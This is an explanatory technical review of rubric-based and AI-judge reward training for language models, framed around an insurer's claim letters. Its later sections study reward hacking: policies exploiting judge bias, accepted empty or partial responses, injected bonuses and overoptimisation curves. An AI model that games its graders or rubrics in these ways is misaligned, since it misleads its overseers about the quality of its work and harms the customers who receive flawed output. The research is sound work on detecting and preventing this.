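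The other gains VentureBeat reports are 8.7 points on BIRD-SQL for the larger model, and 24.7 points on FinanceBench and 19.1 points on BIRD-SQL for the smaller one. The smaller model seems to have had more room to improve.

The quality of the labels is also unclear. Databricks says it "used or created" the datasets and that the FinanceBench training questions were synthetic, but it doesn't say who wrote the answers. Beating a model fine-tuned on machine-written answers would be less impressive than beating one fine-tuned on an expert's. BIRD-SQL is the fairer test, because people wrote the queries in its training set. *TAO* led by only 1.2 points there, though even matching fine-tuning would be a good result for a team without labels.

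In a broader experiment, Databricks ran *TAO* on 175,000 prompts covering coding, mathematics, questions about documents, and chat. The average score on a set of business-related tests rose by 2.4 points for Llama 3.3 70B and by 4.0 points for the older Llama 3.1 70B. Every category improved except coding, which stayed level. These gains are much smaller than those on single tasks, so a team with one task has more reason to use the method than a team that wants a better general assistant. Ammanabrolu thinks a model tuned on business prompts probably gets worse at creative writing, which the insurer could accept.

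In its announcement, the company asks for several thousand prompts, collected from users or generated synthetically, but Ammanabrolu says a customer can bring 10 to 50, which his team expands into a larger and more varied set. He also reports that performance on some tasks drops sharply when the model has only 1 or 3 billion parameters, and that these models aren't enough cheaper to run than one with 8 billion to justify the drop.

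The reward model, DBRM, provides much of the feedback that would otherwise come from labels. Ammanabrolu says that his team built it from an open-source-style language model and put a lot of effort into gathering training data from many kinds of task. He doesn't say whether people or models labelled the data. When asked about doing without labelled data, he replies that "it kind of still is about the data" and that Databricks hides much of it from the customer. One reward model served all the tasks in the announcement, so the effort of collecting its training data is spread across many customers.

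According to Ammanabrolu, the policy learns the reward model's errors if the loop runs for too long. Ideally, he would collect new feedback after each deployment and use it to update the reward model before training again. A customer who follows this advice can start without labels but would collect them after the first deployment.

Databricks uses labels when it has them. It trained a later SQL model, based on Qwen 2.5 32B Coder Instruct, on the labelled BIRD training set, using both *TAO* and rewards from program checks. The model scored 73.5% on the BIRD test, compared with 71.8% for the previous best entry in its category. The 73.5% can't be compared directly with the 56.1 above because the model and the version of SQL were different. The company recommends considering program-checked training whenever enough labelled data is available.

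OpenPipe compared *RULER*, its tool for ranking a group of responses with a judge, against a hand-written reward function, which is a program that scores each attempt at a task. Models trained with *RULER* did slightly better on three of four tasks. This is only weak evidence of an advantage, because if the two methods were equally good, *RULER* would still win at least three of the four tasks by chance 31% of the time.

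Equal performance would be enough to make the tool useful, since OpenPipe says it can make development two to three times faster. But a developer could write a reward function for each of the four tasks. The insurer has no such function for most of what makes a good letter, and the comparison provides little evidence about tasks where nobody can write one.

### What *Rubrics as Rewards* found

Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI ran the most informative set of comparisons. They started with the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had been trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. They trained one policy on about 20,000 medical questions and another on about 20,000 science questions. Each prompt had its own rubric, with 7.5 criteria on average. They used GRPO with 16 sampled responses per prompt, and GPT-4o-mini graded the responses.

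Gunjal and colleagues (ICLR 2026) reported relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench (medicine) and 7% on GPQA-Diamond (science) over training on a judge's direct grades without a rubric. In the first version of the paper, they had put these gains at 28% and 13%.

The first version also compares the alternatives. Where the table gives two numbers, the first is for rubrics written by o3-mini and the second is for rubrics written by GPT-4o.

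| Model or training reward | HealthBench, % | GPQA-Diamond, % |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, untrained | 8.2 | 30.3 |
| Qwen's own instruction-tuned version | 23.6 | 36.0 |
| Grade from 1 to 10, no rubric | 24.9 | 34.1 |
| Grade from 1 to 10 by comparison with a reference answer | 31.6 | 37.8 |
| Generic rubric, weighted sum | 24.7 | 34.9 |
| Prompt-specific rubric, weighted sum | 25.6 and 29.8 | 33.3 and 30.3 |
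| Prompt-specific rubric, one overall grade | 31.1 and 31.9 | 38.6 and 36.6 |

Any training looks good compared with the base model's low score, so the instruction-tuned version is a more useful baseline. The best rubric method scored about eight points higher than that version on HealthBench, but less than three points higher on GPQA-Diamond, a science test. The GPQA-Diamond gain is too small to rely on, because the test has only 198 questions and the method's accuracy varied by about four points between repeated tests.

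A generic rubric was no better than no rubric. Its four criteria were whether the response was correct, complete, concise and helpful, which a judge giving a grade from 1 to 10 probably considers anyway. Like "accurate, clear and complete" in the insurer's first draft, these criteria also leave the judge to supply the facts.

One overall grade based on the rubric beat the weighted sum in every comparison. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that the judge balances the criteria better than fixed weights do. Another possible explanation is how they handled pitfalls, the criteria for common mistakes. In the sum, they give each pitfall a positive weight and expect it to describe good behaviour, such as avoiding misinformation. But they tell the rubric writer to begin pitfalls with "Does not mention", followed by something the response should include. If any of these went into the sum unchanged, a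 response would earn points for leaving that information out. A judge that gives one overall grade can instead treat the criterion as describing a mistake.

A separate experiment tested the parts of the rubric, using overall grades and conversations from HealthBench itself for training. The complete rubrics produced a score of 37.2%. Removing the weights raised it slightly, to 37.6%, and removing the pitfalls raised it to 38.4%. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 35.6%. Replacing the rubrics with the generic one, which has no content specific to the prompt, lowered it to 29.0%, a much larger change than removing the weights made.

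The insurer should still include its criterion against inventing claims. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models are poor at predicting another model's mistakes, so the generated pitfalls may have been too vague to help. The insurer would write its own pitfalls after reading bad letters.

### With and without reference answers

Another of the paper's experiments is most relevant to insurers and other teams without good example answers. Gunjal and colleagues trained models on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations, for which physicians had written rubrics and, in most cases, ideal answers. They tested each model on other HealthBench conversations.

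| Training method | Score, % |
|---|---|
| Imitating the experts' answers | 20.4 |
| Grade from 1 to 10, no rubric | 23.9 |
| Grade from 1 to 10 by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Generated rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Generated rubric, written with a reference answer | 35.9 |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8 |

Replacing a plain grade with a rubric written without a reference answer added 8.1 points. Giving the rubric writer the reference answer added another 3.9. So about two-thirds of the improvement needed no reference answers, which is encouraging for the insurer.

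Gunjal and colleagues emphasise the remaining third and say that rubrics written without references miss subtle criteria. They also write that even their weakest rubric method "significantly surpasses" grading against a reference answer, but the scores are 32.0% and 31.7%. Two of their tables appear to describe the same training setup but give it scores of 35.9% and 37.2%, so neither this 0.3-point difference nor the 1.1-point gap between generated and physicians' rubrics is large enough to show which is better. Teams that can't afford physicians may therefore do about as well with generated rubrics, provided they have the reference answers.

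A better rubric writer can make up for some of the loss from not having reference answers. Rubrics by o3-mini led to a score of 35.9% when written with reference answers and 32.4% without them. GPT-4o's rubrics, also written without them, led to 34.2%, which closed about half the gap. Among the open models, size hardly mattered. Rubrics by Qwen models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters led to scores of 31.9%, 31.1% and 32.7%.

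The training prompts also matter. With rubrics and reference answers from o3-mini, a model trained on 3,500 HealthBench conversations scored 35.9%, while one trained on 20,000 other medical questions scored 31.1%. The insurer should probably train on a few thousand of its own claims before looking for more data elsewhere.

Imitating the experts' answers produced the lowest score in the table, below even that of Qwen's instruction-tuned model. HealthBench gives points for each item on a list, and a physician's answer may leave out items that another physician would put on the list, so the low score doesn't show that physicians write poor answers. A policy trained with a rubric learns to cover many points, which HealthBench also rewards. Some of the rubric's advantage may come from this similarity between training and testing.

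### Checklists compared with reward models

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared rubrics with ordinary reward models in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback, turns each user instruction into a checklist. For example, a request for a short French poem about rain might become three questions, about the length, the topic and the language. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct acts as the judge and scores each item, and a program helps score items that code can check. The researchers combine the scores to choose the better response in each pair, then train the policy on the pairs with DPO.

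The researchers applied the method to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using checklists for about 130,000 instructions. The model improved on all five benchmarks. It gained 6 points on InFoBench, 3 on Arena-Hard and 4 on FollowBench's strict measure, which requires a response to satisfy every constraint. Each alternative, including reward models trained on preferences, failed to improve the model on at least one of the five.

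The gains are smaller than the rise from 8.2% to 31.9% in *Rubrics as Rewards*, but this model already followed instructions well before training. The insurer would also start with an instruction-tuned model, so it should expect an improvement closer to these smaller gains.

The method uses no reference answers and no human preferences between responses to its training instructions. It still depends on whatever human labels were used to train the 72-billion-parameter judge. Language models also graded most of the benchmarks. The exception was IFEval, which a program can grade.

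### Research plans judged by experts

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) studies the task closest to the insurer's problem. A model has to write a plan for reaching a research goal within given constraints. As with a claim letter, there are many good responses, and no program can check whether a plan is good. Carrying out every plan to see if it worked would be too slow and expensive, and in medicine it could be dangerous.

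A language model read published papers and extracted a research goal and a rubric from each. The policy, Qwen3-30B-A3B, saw the goal and wrote plans. The judge was a frozen copy of the same model from before training, and it also saw the rubric. The judge was no more capable than the policy at the start, so its advantage came from seeing the rubric and from grading plans, which is easier than writing them.

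Machine learning experts spent a total of 225 hours comparing plans and checking rubrics. They preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of the research goals, and they approved 84% of the extracted rubrics. For medical goals and goals from new preprints, the researchers used a group of leading language models to grade the plans and found relative improvements of 12% to 22%.

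These human judgments are the best evidence in this section that training on a rubric can produce work that experts prefer on a task with no correct answer. But the experts judged how good the plans looked, and nobody carried them out. A plan that mentions more controls and possible problems may look better than one that would work equally well.

The study didn't need people to write new labels for training, but its rubrics depend on human expertise. Researchers have already worked out how to pursue a published paper's goal, so the paper serves as a reference answer. The insurer has something similar in its archive. The assessor's notes and the final decision show which facts and which clause decided each claim, and a model could extract criteria from them even though no good letter exists.

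### Is the policy only copying a stronger model?

In many of these studies, the judge is a larger or better-trained model than the policy, so training might just transfer some of the judge's ability to the policy, which is called distillation. If it does only that, the policy could hardly become better than the judge at the task. The insurer could also skip reinforcement learning and fine-tune its own model on letters written by the stronger model.

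The co-scientist study is strong evidence against this explanation, because its judge was a copy of the starting policy. Lee and colleagues also found that training on AI labels improved on the supervised baseline when the judge was the same size as the policy, and even when it was the same model. Human raters assessed those results too. Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding model, which graded its own responses, is another case, though it had first learned from human-written examples.

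In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues tested the effect of judge size by training the same 7-billion-parameter policy on medical questions with four different judges, with and without rubrics.

| Judge | With rubric, % | Without rubric, % |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9 | 25.3 |
| Qwen 32B | 26.2 | 25.4 |
| Qwen 14B | 25.0 | 24.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 26.7 | 22.0 |

With a rubric, the 7B judge, which was no larger than the policy, produced a result 1.2 points below GPT-4o-mini's, compared with 3.3 points below without one. The rubric helped the smallest judge most, but the results don't follow a neat pattern, since the 14B judge gained almost nothing. Gunjal and colleagues say that rubrics allow small judges to come close to the quality of large ones, but the evidence is suggestive at best because each judge appears to have had only one run.

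The researchers also tested whether judges gave higher scores to physicians' ideal answers than to versions that another model, o3, had deliberately made worse. Rubrics improved accuracy for judges of every size, and the smallest benefited most. But the altered versions had faults such as a missing warning or a vague dose, and the researchers had checked that each was clearly worse. Telling these answers apart is easier than choosing between two that were both meant to be good, so the test shows only that rubrics help judges notice known faults.

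Even with a small judge, the policy can copy a stronger model's knowledge through the rubric. In the judge-size test, the rubrics still came from a strong model. A criterion can state the answer outright, whereas a grade from 1 to 10 contains at most 3.3 bits of information about a response. Suppose GPT-4o writes the criterion "Names clause 4.2, which excludes gradual leaks" and a small judge checks it. Training will teach the policy GPT-4o's interpretation of the insurance contract, even if the small judge couldn't have produced it.

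In the comparison of rubric writers, rubrics by a 7B Qwen model without reference answers led to a score of 31.9%, eight points above training without a rubric. Rubrics by GPT-4o added another 2.3 points, and rubrics by o3-mini with a reference answer led to a score 4.0 points above the 7B model's. Most of the improvement therefore remained when a model no larger than the policy wrote the rubric, but GPT-4o-mini was still the judge. The co-scientist study removed the stronger judge but kept rubrics from published papers. A study with neither would be a cleaner test.

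Given these results, copying alone is unlikely to explain all the gains, although some copying probably happens whenever a stronger model writes the rubric. For the insurer, this is mainly a question of cost. It should first try fine-tuning on a few hundred letters written by the best model it can afford, and use reinforcement learning only if that produces better letters.

### Do the tests share the judge's tastes?

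A policy can also score well because the model that grades the test shares biases with the judge that trained it. This could have inflated the results in *Rubrics as Rewards*, which used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in both training and the HealthBench test. If GPT-4o-mini gives undeserved credit for a confident tone, training will make the policy more confident and its test score will rise.

Using a different judge model for the test reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because language models are trained on similar text and often on each other's outputs, so they may share a bias towards long, well-organised answers. Physicians wrote the HealthBench criteria, which limits the effect of GPT-4o-mini's biases, but the model still judges whether a response meets the criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, some gains disappeared when stronger judges checked them.

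Tests graded with answer keys avoid the problem, and they generally show smaller gains. Bhattarai and colleagues reported a gain of 45.6 points when the training judge also graded the test, but only about 8 points on GPQA. In *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation*, the full method gained 7.4 points on ResearchQA, which a different judge graded, and 4.8 points on GPQA-Diamond. If the baseline was again near 34%, the 7% relative gain in the ICLR version of *Rubrics as Rewards* is about 2.5 points, or about five more correct answers out of 198.

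The difference doesn't directly measure how much the judges' scores are inflated, because choosing one of four options is a different task from explaining a diagnosis or planning an experiment. A model can get better at explaining without knowing more science. The insurer's model could pass every test on contract law and still write letters that nobody understands. Tests with answer keys can show that training hasn't harmed a model's knowledge, but not that its letters are clearer.

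Lee and colleagues had human readers evaluate summaries and conversations, and Goel and colleagues had experts evaluate research plans. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers found that training on a judge's labels made the models less harmful. In all three cases, people preferred the trained models to the ones they started from, so shared tastes can't explain the whole improvement. People have their own tastes, including a liking for length, but these are at least independent of the judge's.

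Most papers on rubric methods evaluate them only with model judges and answer keys, so the size of the gain in human preference is still unknown for most of these methods. The insurer can measure it for its own letters with a small test in which claims handlers compare letters from before and after training on 100 claims, without knowing which is which. A win rate of 70%, like the one in the co-scientist study, would be clearly better than an even split, because the margin of error is about ten points. If the true rate were 55%, the insurer would need nearly 400 claims to distinguish it from an even split.

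### Labels and evaluators in each study

The table covers the studies this section describes in detail. Entries marked "very probably" rest on the earlier inference that the makers of these language models used human labels to train them.

| Study | Human outputs to imitate | Human preferences for this task | Reference answers behind the rubric | Human labels inside the judge | Who or what checked the result |
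|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, AI labels | Yes, for summaries | Only to compare judge prompts | No rubric | Very probably | Human raters |
| Databricks, *TAO* | No | No | No rubric by default | Not stated | The vendor, on public and internal benchmarks |
| OpenPipe, *RULER* | No | No | No | Very probably | The vendor, on four tasks |
| Gunjal and colleagues | No | No | Yes, in the main method | Very probably | The training judge with physicians' rubrics, and an answer key |
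| Viswanathan and colleagues | No | No | No | Very probably | Mostly language models, with a program for IFEval |
| Goel and colleagues | No | No | Yes, published papers | Very probably | Human experts for machine learning, language models for other fields |

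## When training exploits the judge's mistakes

Training reinforces whatever earns a high grade, including letters that earn it through a mistake by the judge. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Bias is error that depends on something in the letter, such as a warm closing line that the judge overrates, while noise is error that varies at random. A policy can learn the wrong thing from bias, such as to write warm closing lines, but it can't learn to exploit noise, which mostly just slows training down. Wang and colleagues define reward hacking as a rise in average bias during training while average quality stalls or falls.

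### Why the top score overstates quality

Even an unbiased judge overrates the winning letter. Suppose the quality of the insurer's letters is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, and the judge adds an independent, normally distributed error with the same standard deviation. The variances add to 2, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The scores have a standard deviation of 1.41, so the winning letter scores an average of 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50 points above the mean. Half the variation in the scores comes from the judge's errors, so on average half of the winner's lead does too, and the letter's quality is only 1.25 points above the mean. A perfect judge would have picked a letter 1.77 points above the mean.

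Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule:

expected gain in quality = gain in score · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If the insurer found a judge whose errors had half the spread, the fraction would rise from 0.5 to 0.8, and the letter the judge scored highest out of 16 would be 1.58 points better than average.

In this example, quality still rises with the score because the fraction is the same at every score. Sampling more letters would always help, although the highest-scoring one would always be worse than its score. Gao and colleagues point out that quality could never fall if independent errors of this kind were the only problem, but it did fall in their experiments.

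This can happen only if the highest scores come mainly from the judge's errors. That can occur when the judge becomes less accurate as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers were always better. The model learns to reward length itself, and continues to do so after the policy's answers have become longer than any in that data and extra length no longer helps.

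Training can also go wrong when the judge's errors have heavy tails, meaning that very large errors are much more common than in a normal distribution. A very high score then probably comes from one huge error and is weak evidence of quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that in many such cases, pushing the score ever higher leaves quality no better than before training, even with a KL penalty. In other cases, quality keeps improving despite the errors.

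A rubric score usually lies between 0 and 1, so its errors can't be huge. But a rare mistake that gives a letter full marks has much the same effect as a huge error. Suppose a judge is perfect except that one letter in 100 has a flaw that the judge mistakenly rewards with full marks, and these letters are of average quality. The table compares this judge with the noisy one above.

| Letters sampled | Quality gain with the noisy judge | Quality gain with the rare flaw |
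|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| 64 | 1.66 | 1.23 |
| 256 | 2.00 | 0.22 |

With groups of 16 letters, the judge with the rare flaw is the better choice. With groups of 256, 92% contain at least one letter it misgrades, and that letter wins, so most of the gain disappears. If the misgraded letters were worse than average, for example because they contained a false promise, quality would end up lower than at the start. A test on a few dozen ordinary letters would probably favour this judge, because it grades 99% of letters perfectly.

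### How quality rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall with models from the GPT-3 generation. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They called its scores the gold reward and used them to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimised a policy against each one. The smaller model's score was the proxy reward, and the gold reward showed whether the responses were really improving.

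The gold reward first rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues describe it as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and the starting model:

best-of-n sampling: gold reward = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d · (a − b · log d)

Both a and b depend on the reward model. Roughly, a measures how much quality each unit of distance from the starting model adds at first, and b measures how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that gain. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, and d is its square root, so d is about 1.35 for the best of 16 samples and about 2.43 for the best of 1,000.

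Training should stop where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n sampling, this peak is at d = a/(2b), halfway to the point where the whole gain has disappeared. For reinforcement learning, it is at d = e^(a/b − 1), only 37% of the way to the corresponding point, so the decline is more drawn out. Both formulas were fitted to data rather than derived from theory, and the one for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the start. But Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

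Larger reward models had a smaller b, so quality peaked later and higher. More training data generally helped too, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy started with better responses and gained less from training, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

In these experiments, a KL penalty worked like stopping training early and didn't improve the gold reward at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings. They also calculate that, under some simplifying assumptions, splitting training into k stages and training a new reward model for each would raise the final gold reward by b · d · log k. This supports Ammanabrolu's advice to keep updating the reward model, but an insurer without labels would have no new feedback to use.

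Switching to DPO doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and similar methods, measured quality by GPT-4's preferences, and found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fitted the results. Correcting for response length did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

The gold reward is also a model's score, so errors that the two reward models shared would not show up as a decline. The experiments also used reward models trained on preferences instead of judges with written criteria. The insurer therefore can't use the formulas to decide when to stop training, but they are a reason to expect a peak.

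### A weak judge and a strong judge

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for the same pattern with rubric judges. They chose GPT-4o-mini as the weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one from the judges whose error rates they had measured. They then used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in four separate runs, one with each judge on 12,519 medical prompts and one with each judge on 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric, and each run went through its prompts five times. The runs differed only in judge and prompts.

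A reference panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded responses to 300 test prompts per subject at regular checkpoints but never supplied rewards. The panel used the same rubrics as the training judges, so any gap between its scores and a judge's came from how they applied the criteria.

The main measure is the exploitation rate, which is the share by weight of the judge's new credits since the previous checkpoint that all three panel models reject. Suppose the insurer's judge starts to credit one letter for stating the decision first (weight 3), another for naming the clause (weight 3) and a third for giving the appeal deadline (weight 2). If all three panel models reject only the credit for naming the clause, the exploitation rate is 3/8, or about 38%.

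| Run | False positives before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak judge | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong judge | 4.8% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science, strong judge | 5.5% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The two columns use different totals. The false-positive rate is a share of all the judge's verdicts, including those on the many criteria that the untrained model plainly failed, while the exploitation rate is a share of new credits only. Even so, the false-positive rate before training was a poor predictor of how much of the later progress would be false.

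The exploitation rate can rise because false credits become more common or because real improvements become rarer, so a rise doesn't by itself show that the responses got worse. As a separate check, GPT-4.1, which was neither a training judge nor on the panel, graded responses to 1,000 HealthBench conversations.

| Training step | Weak judge, HealthBench score | Strong judge, HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
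| 0 | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 100 | 25.5% | 26.6% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 30.3% |
| 350 | 28.5% | 31.9% |
| 450 | 27.7% | 31.6% |

With the weak judge, the score peaked at step 200 and then declined. Mahmoud and colleagues say that the policy lost 25% of its gain, but their scores imply 19%. The weak judge's own grades were highest at or near the end of training, so they did not reveal the decline.

The policy trained with the weak judge was still well above its starting score when training ended. The panel's scores also rose, from 24.6% of the available medical reward to 37.9% at step 350, then slipped to 36.0% by step 450. A weak judge can therefore be good enough for a short training run. But training with the strong judge raised the HealthBench score by 10.2 points over the whole run, compared with 6.3 for the weak one. The insurer would have to weigh that difference against the strong judge's higher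 price. The next section discusses whether a higher rubric score means a better answer overall.

A larger policy didn't solve the problem. With the weak medical judge, versions of the policy with 14 and 32 billion parameters earned higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. Gao and colleagues had also found that larger policies were no less prone to overoptimisation.

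The panel makes mistakes too. Mahmoud and colleagues compared it with human experts on about 3,200 verdicts per subject, using macro-F1, on which 100 means perfect agreement. The panel's unanimous verdicts scored about 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The strong judge alone also scored about 80, so some of the credits that the panel rejected in that judge's runs may have been correct. Each run used only one random seed, so repeating the training could change the exact rates.

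### Three ways to earn credit by mistake

Mahmoud and colleagues collected all 53,447 false credits from the four runs. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the judge's and the panel's explanations and wrote a sentence about what the judge had failed to check. A smaller model then sorted the sentences into groups. The examples in the table show how these mistakes might look in claim letters.

| What the judge accepts | Share of false credits | Criterion | Letter that wrongly earns credit |
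|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a criterion instead of all of it | 36.0% | Names clause 4.2 and explains how it applies | Names clause 4.2 without explaining it |
| Something implied instead of stated | 34.6% | Gives the deadline for an appeal | Advises the customer to appeal promptly |
| A related point instead of the required one | 29.4% | Explains that the contract excludes slow leaks | Mentions that some water damage is excluded |

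The most common mistake, accounting for 32.9% of all false credits, was checking only one of two required conditions. The judge's instructions already required a response to satisfy every part of a criterion to receive credit, so repeating this in the prompt may not help much. Shen and colleagues recommend splitting the criterion in two, which would give the judge only one condition to check at a time.

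Splitting criteria doesn't help with the other two groups. A deadline is already a single requirement, but a judge can still infer a deadline from a sentence that doesn't state one. Rewording the criterion as "gives the date by which the customer must appeal" should make that mistake less likely, although Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test any rewording.

The weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the mix of mistakes was almost the same for both and hardly changed during training or between subjects. The policies produced more of the nearly adequate responses that the judges had accepted from the start, rather than ingenious new exploits. The insurer can anticipate this problem more easily because it can find such letters among those its starting model already writes.

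These false credits are hard to notice in a finished letter, because a letter that names the right clause, mentions an appeal and discusses water damage looks competent. The customer discovers the problem when they look for the reason the claim failed or the deadline to appeal.

### Adding biases on purpose

With a real judge, it's difficult to tell which bias caused which change in the responses, or when the policy began to exploit it. Wang and colleagues therefore built CHERRL, a training environment where they add the bias themselves. One judge grades the response against the rubric, and another adds half a point if it finds a chosen feature. Training uses the total, but the researchers record the two parts separately.

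Researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of general instructions. They ran four experiments on each dataset, one for each type of bonus: particular words, friendly phrases, self-praise and a fixed structure.

They date the start of reward hacking to the first step at which the total score has moved clearly above the rubric score and the rewarded feature has become common among the responses with the highest totals. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and chose the step that came up most often. By this measure, the policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight experiments.

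| Dataset and rewarded feature | Start of hacking, step | Odds ratio | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, friendly phrases | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench, particular words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| HealthBench, fixed structure | None | Not given | Not given |
| VerInstruct, particular words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct, fixed structure | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
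| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| VerInstruct, friendly phrases | None | Not given | Not given |

The benchmark is HealthBench for the first dataset and IFBench, a test of following instructions, for the second. Before training, the model scored 42.8 on HealthBench and 31.7 on IFBench. Training without a bonus raised these scores to 47.4 and 33.3. All six hacked models scored lower than the models trained without a bonus, and four of them scored lower than the original model.

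The odds ratio helps explain the timing. It compares the odds of the rewarded feature appearing in responses that met the rubric reasonably well with the odds of it appearing in the rest, during the first 60 steps. If 10% of the good responses and 17% of the others praised themselves, the odds would be 0.11 and 0.20, and the ratio would be about 0.54. A ratio of 1 means the feature was equally common in both groups.

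On both datasets, features with higher ratios led to hacking sooner. Wang and colleagues suggest that a feature common in good responses spreads with them, because training reinforces the whole response. When a feature appears mostly in poor responses, those responses earn the bonus but lose points on the rubric, so the feature spreads slowly. The insurer's judge might overrate letters that close warmly and letters that contain the sentence "This letter fully explains our decision". If the starting model's better letters tend to close warmly, the warm closing will spread first.

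The explanation is plausible, but it rests on only six runs. If the ratio had no effect on timing, the order would still match on both datasets by chance one time in 36. The order also matches less well across datasets, since the VerInstruct run with particular words had the highest ratio of all, yet its hacking started later than in two of the HealthBench runs.

Once hacking had begun, most of the features spread quickly, but the fixed structure did not. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced it in only 66% of attempts, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A larger bonus didn't speed up its spread, as the share of top-scoring responses with the structure took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30% whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1. A bias may therefore do less damage when the feature the judge overrates is hard for the policy to produce.

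Half a point is a very large bonus when the rubric score runs from 0 to 1, and most real biases are probably smaller. The rubric score also came from a language model with its own biases, so the experiment separates the added bias from the judge's usual scoring, not from true quality. The benchmark scores are better evidence of real damage.

### Predicting which flaw comes first

Wang and colleagues suspect that the two features that the policies never exploited were too rare for training to pick up. A policy can learn a flaw only if it sometimes produces it and the judge sometimes accepts it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions in one number:

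exposure = responses per step · share with the flaw · share of those the judge accepts

Exposure is the expected number of responses with the flaw that the judge rewards at each training step. Suppose the insurer trains on 256 letters per step. If 2% of them name a clause without explaining it and the judge accepts 60% of these, the exposure is 256 × 0.02 × 0.6, or about 3.

Lyu and colleagues tested the idea on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and the judge decided whether its answer matched a reference answer. The flaws were 14 known kinds of empty response, such as an unsupported claim to be correct, that some judges accept as right answers. The untrained policy produced them only 19 times in 174,760 responses, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on examples that contained the flaws, at rates that varied by flaw and by run.

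They then ran GRPO for 300 steps in 36 main runs with seven judges. A run counted as exploited if the share of responses that were wrong, had a given flaw and were accepted by the judge rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests. In all 12 exploited runs, the policy first exploited the flaw with the highest exposure before training. Picking the flaw that the judge accepted most often would have predicted this first flaw in only six runs, and picking the one that the policy produced most often would have done so in only two.

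Additional runs tested frequency against acceptance rate by adding only two flaws to the fine-tuning examples, one that the policy produced more often and one that the judge accepted more often. In one run, the more common flaw appeared in 2.1% of the policy's responses and the judge accepted it 61% of the time, while the other appeared in 0.6% and was accepted 90% of the time. Their exposures were 3.3 and 1.4, and the policy exploited the more common flaw first. In another run, the policy exploited a flaw with a frequency of 1.4% and an acceptance rate of 90% before one with a frequency of 1.9% and an acceptance rate of 30%. Exposure correctly predicted which flaw the policy would exploit first in all six runs of this kind.

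It also roughly predicted when a flaw would take hold. The policy had to collect a few hundred false rewards first, so doubling the exposure roughly halved the time needed. The fitted formula puts the start at about step 140 for an exposure of 2 and step 70 for an exposure of 4. In the main runs, no flaw with an exposure below 1.92 took hold within the 300 steps.

A judge's ordinary accuracy was a poor predictor of whether the policy would exploit it. One judge classified the policy's normal answers with 97.9% accuracy, yet the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model it was built from was 93.3% accurate, but the policy exploited that model in only one of three runs. The more accurate judge was much more likely to accept empty responses, which rarely appear in normal accuracy tests.

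### Why hard prompts are riskier

In these experiments, the policy exploited the judge's flaws only on problems it had solved once or twice in eight attempts beforehand. On problems it had solved five to seven times, it exploited no flaws, even at exposures of up to 9.4.

GRPO's advantages offer an explanation. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight responses in a group, each accepted response has an advantage of

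√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

If the judge accepts only an empty response in a group, that response gets an advantage of +2.47. If the judge also accepts four correct responses, the empty response gets only +0.72. At the start of training, the easily fooled judges accepted about a fifth of responses to hard problems and nearly two-thirds of responses to easy ones. On average, a false reward therefore gave an advantage about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones.

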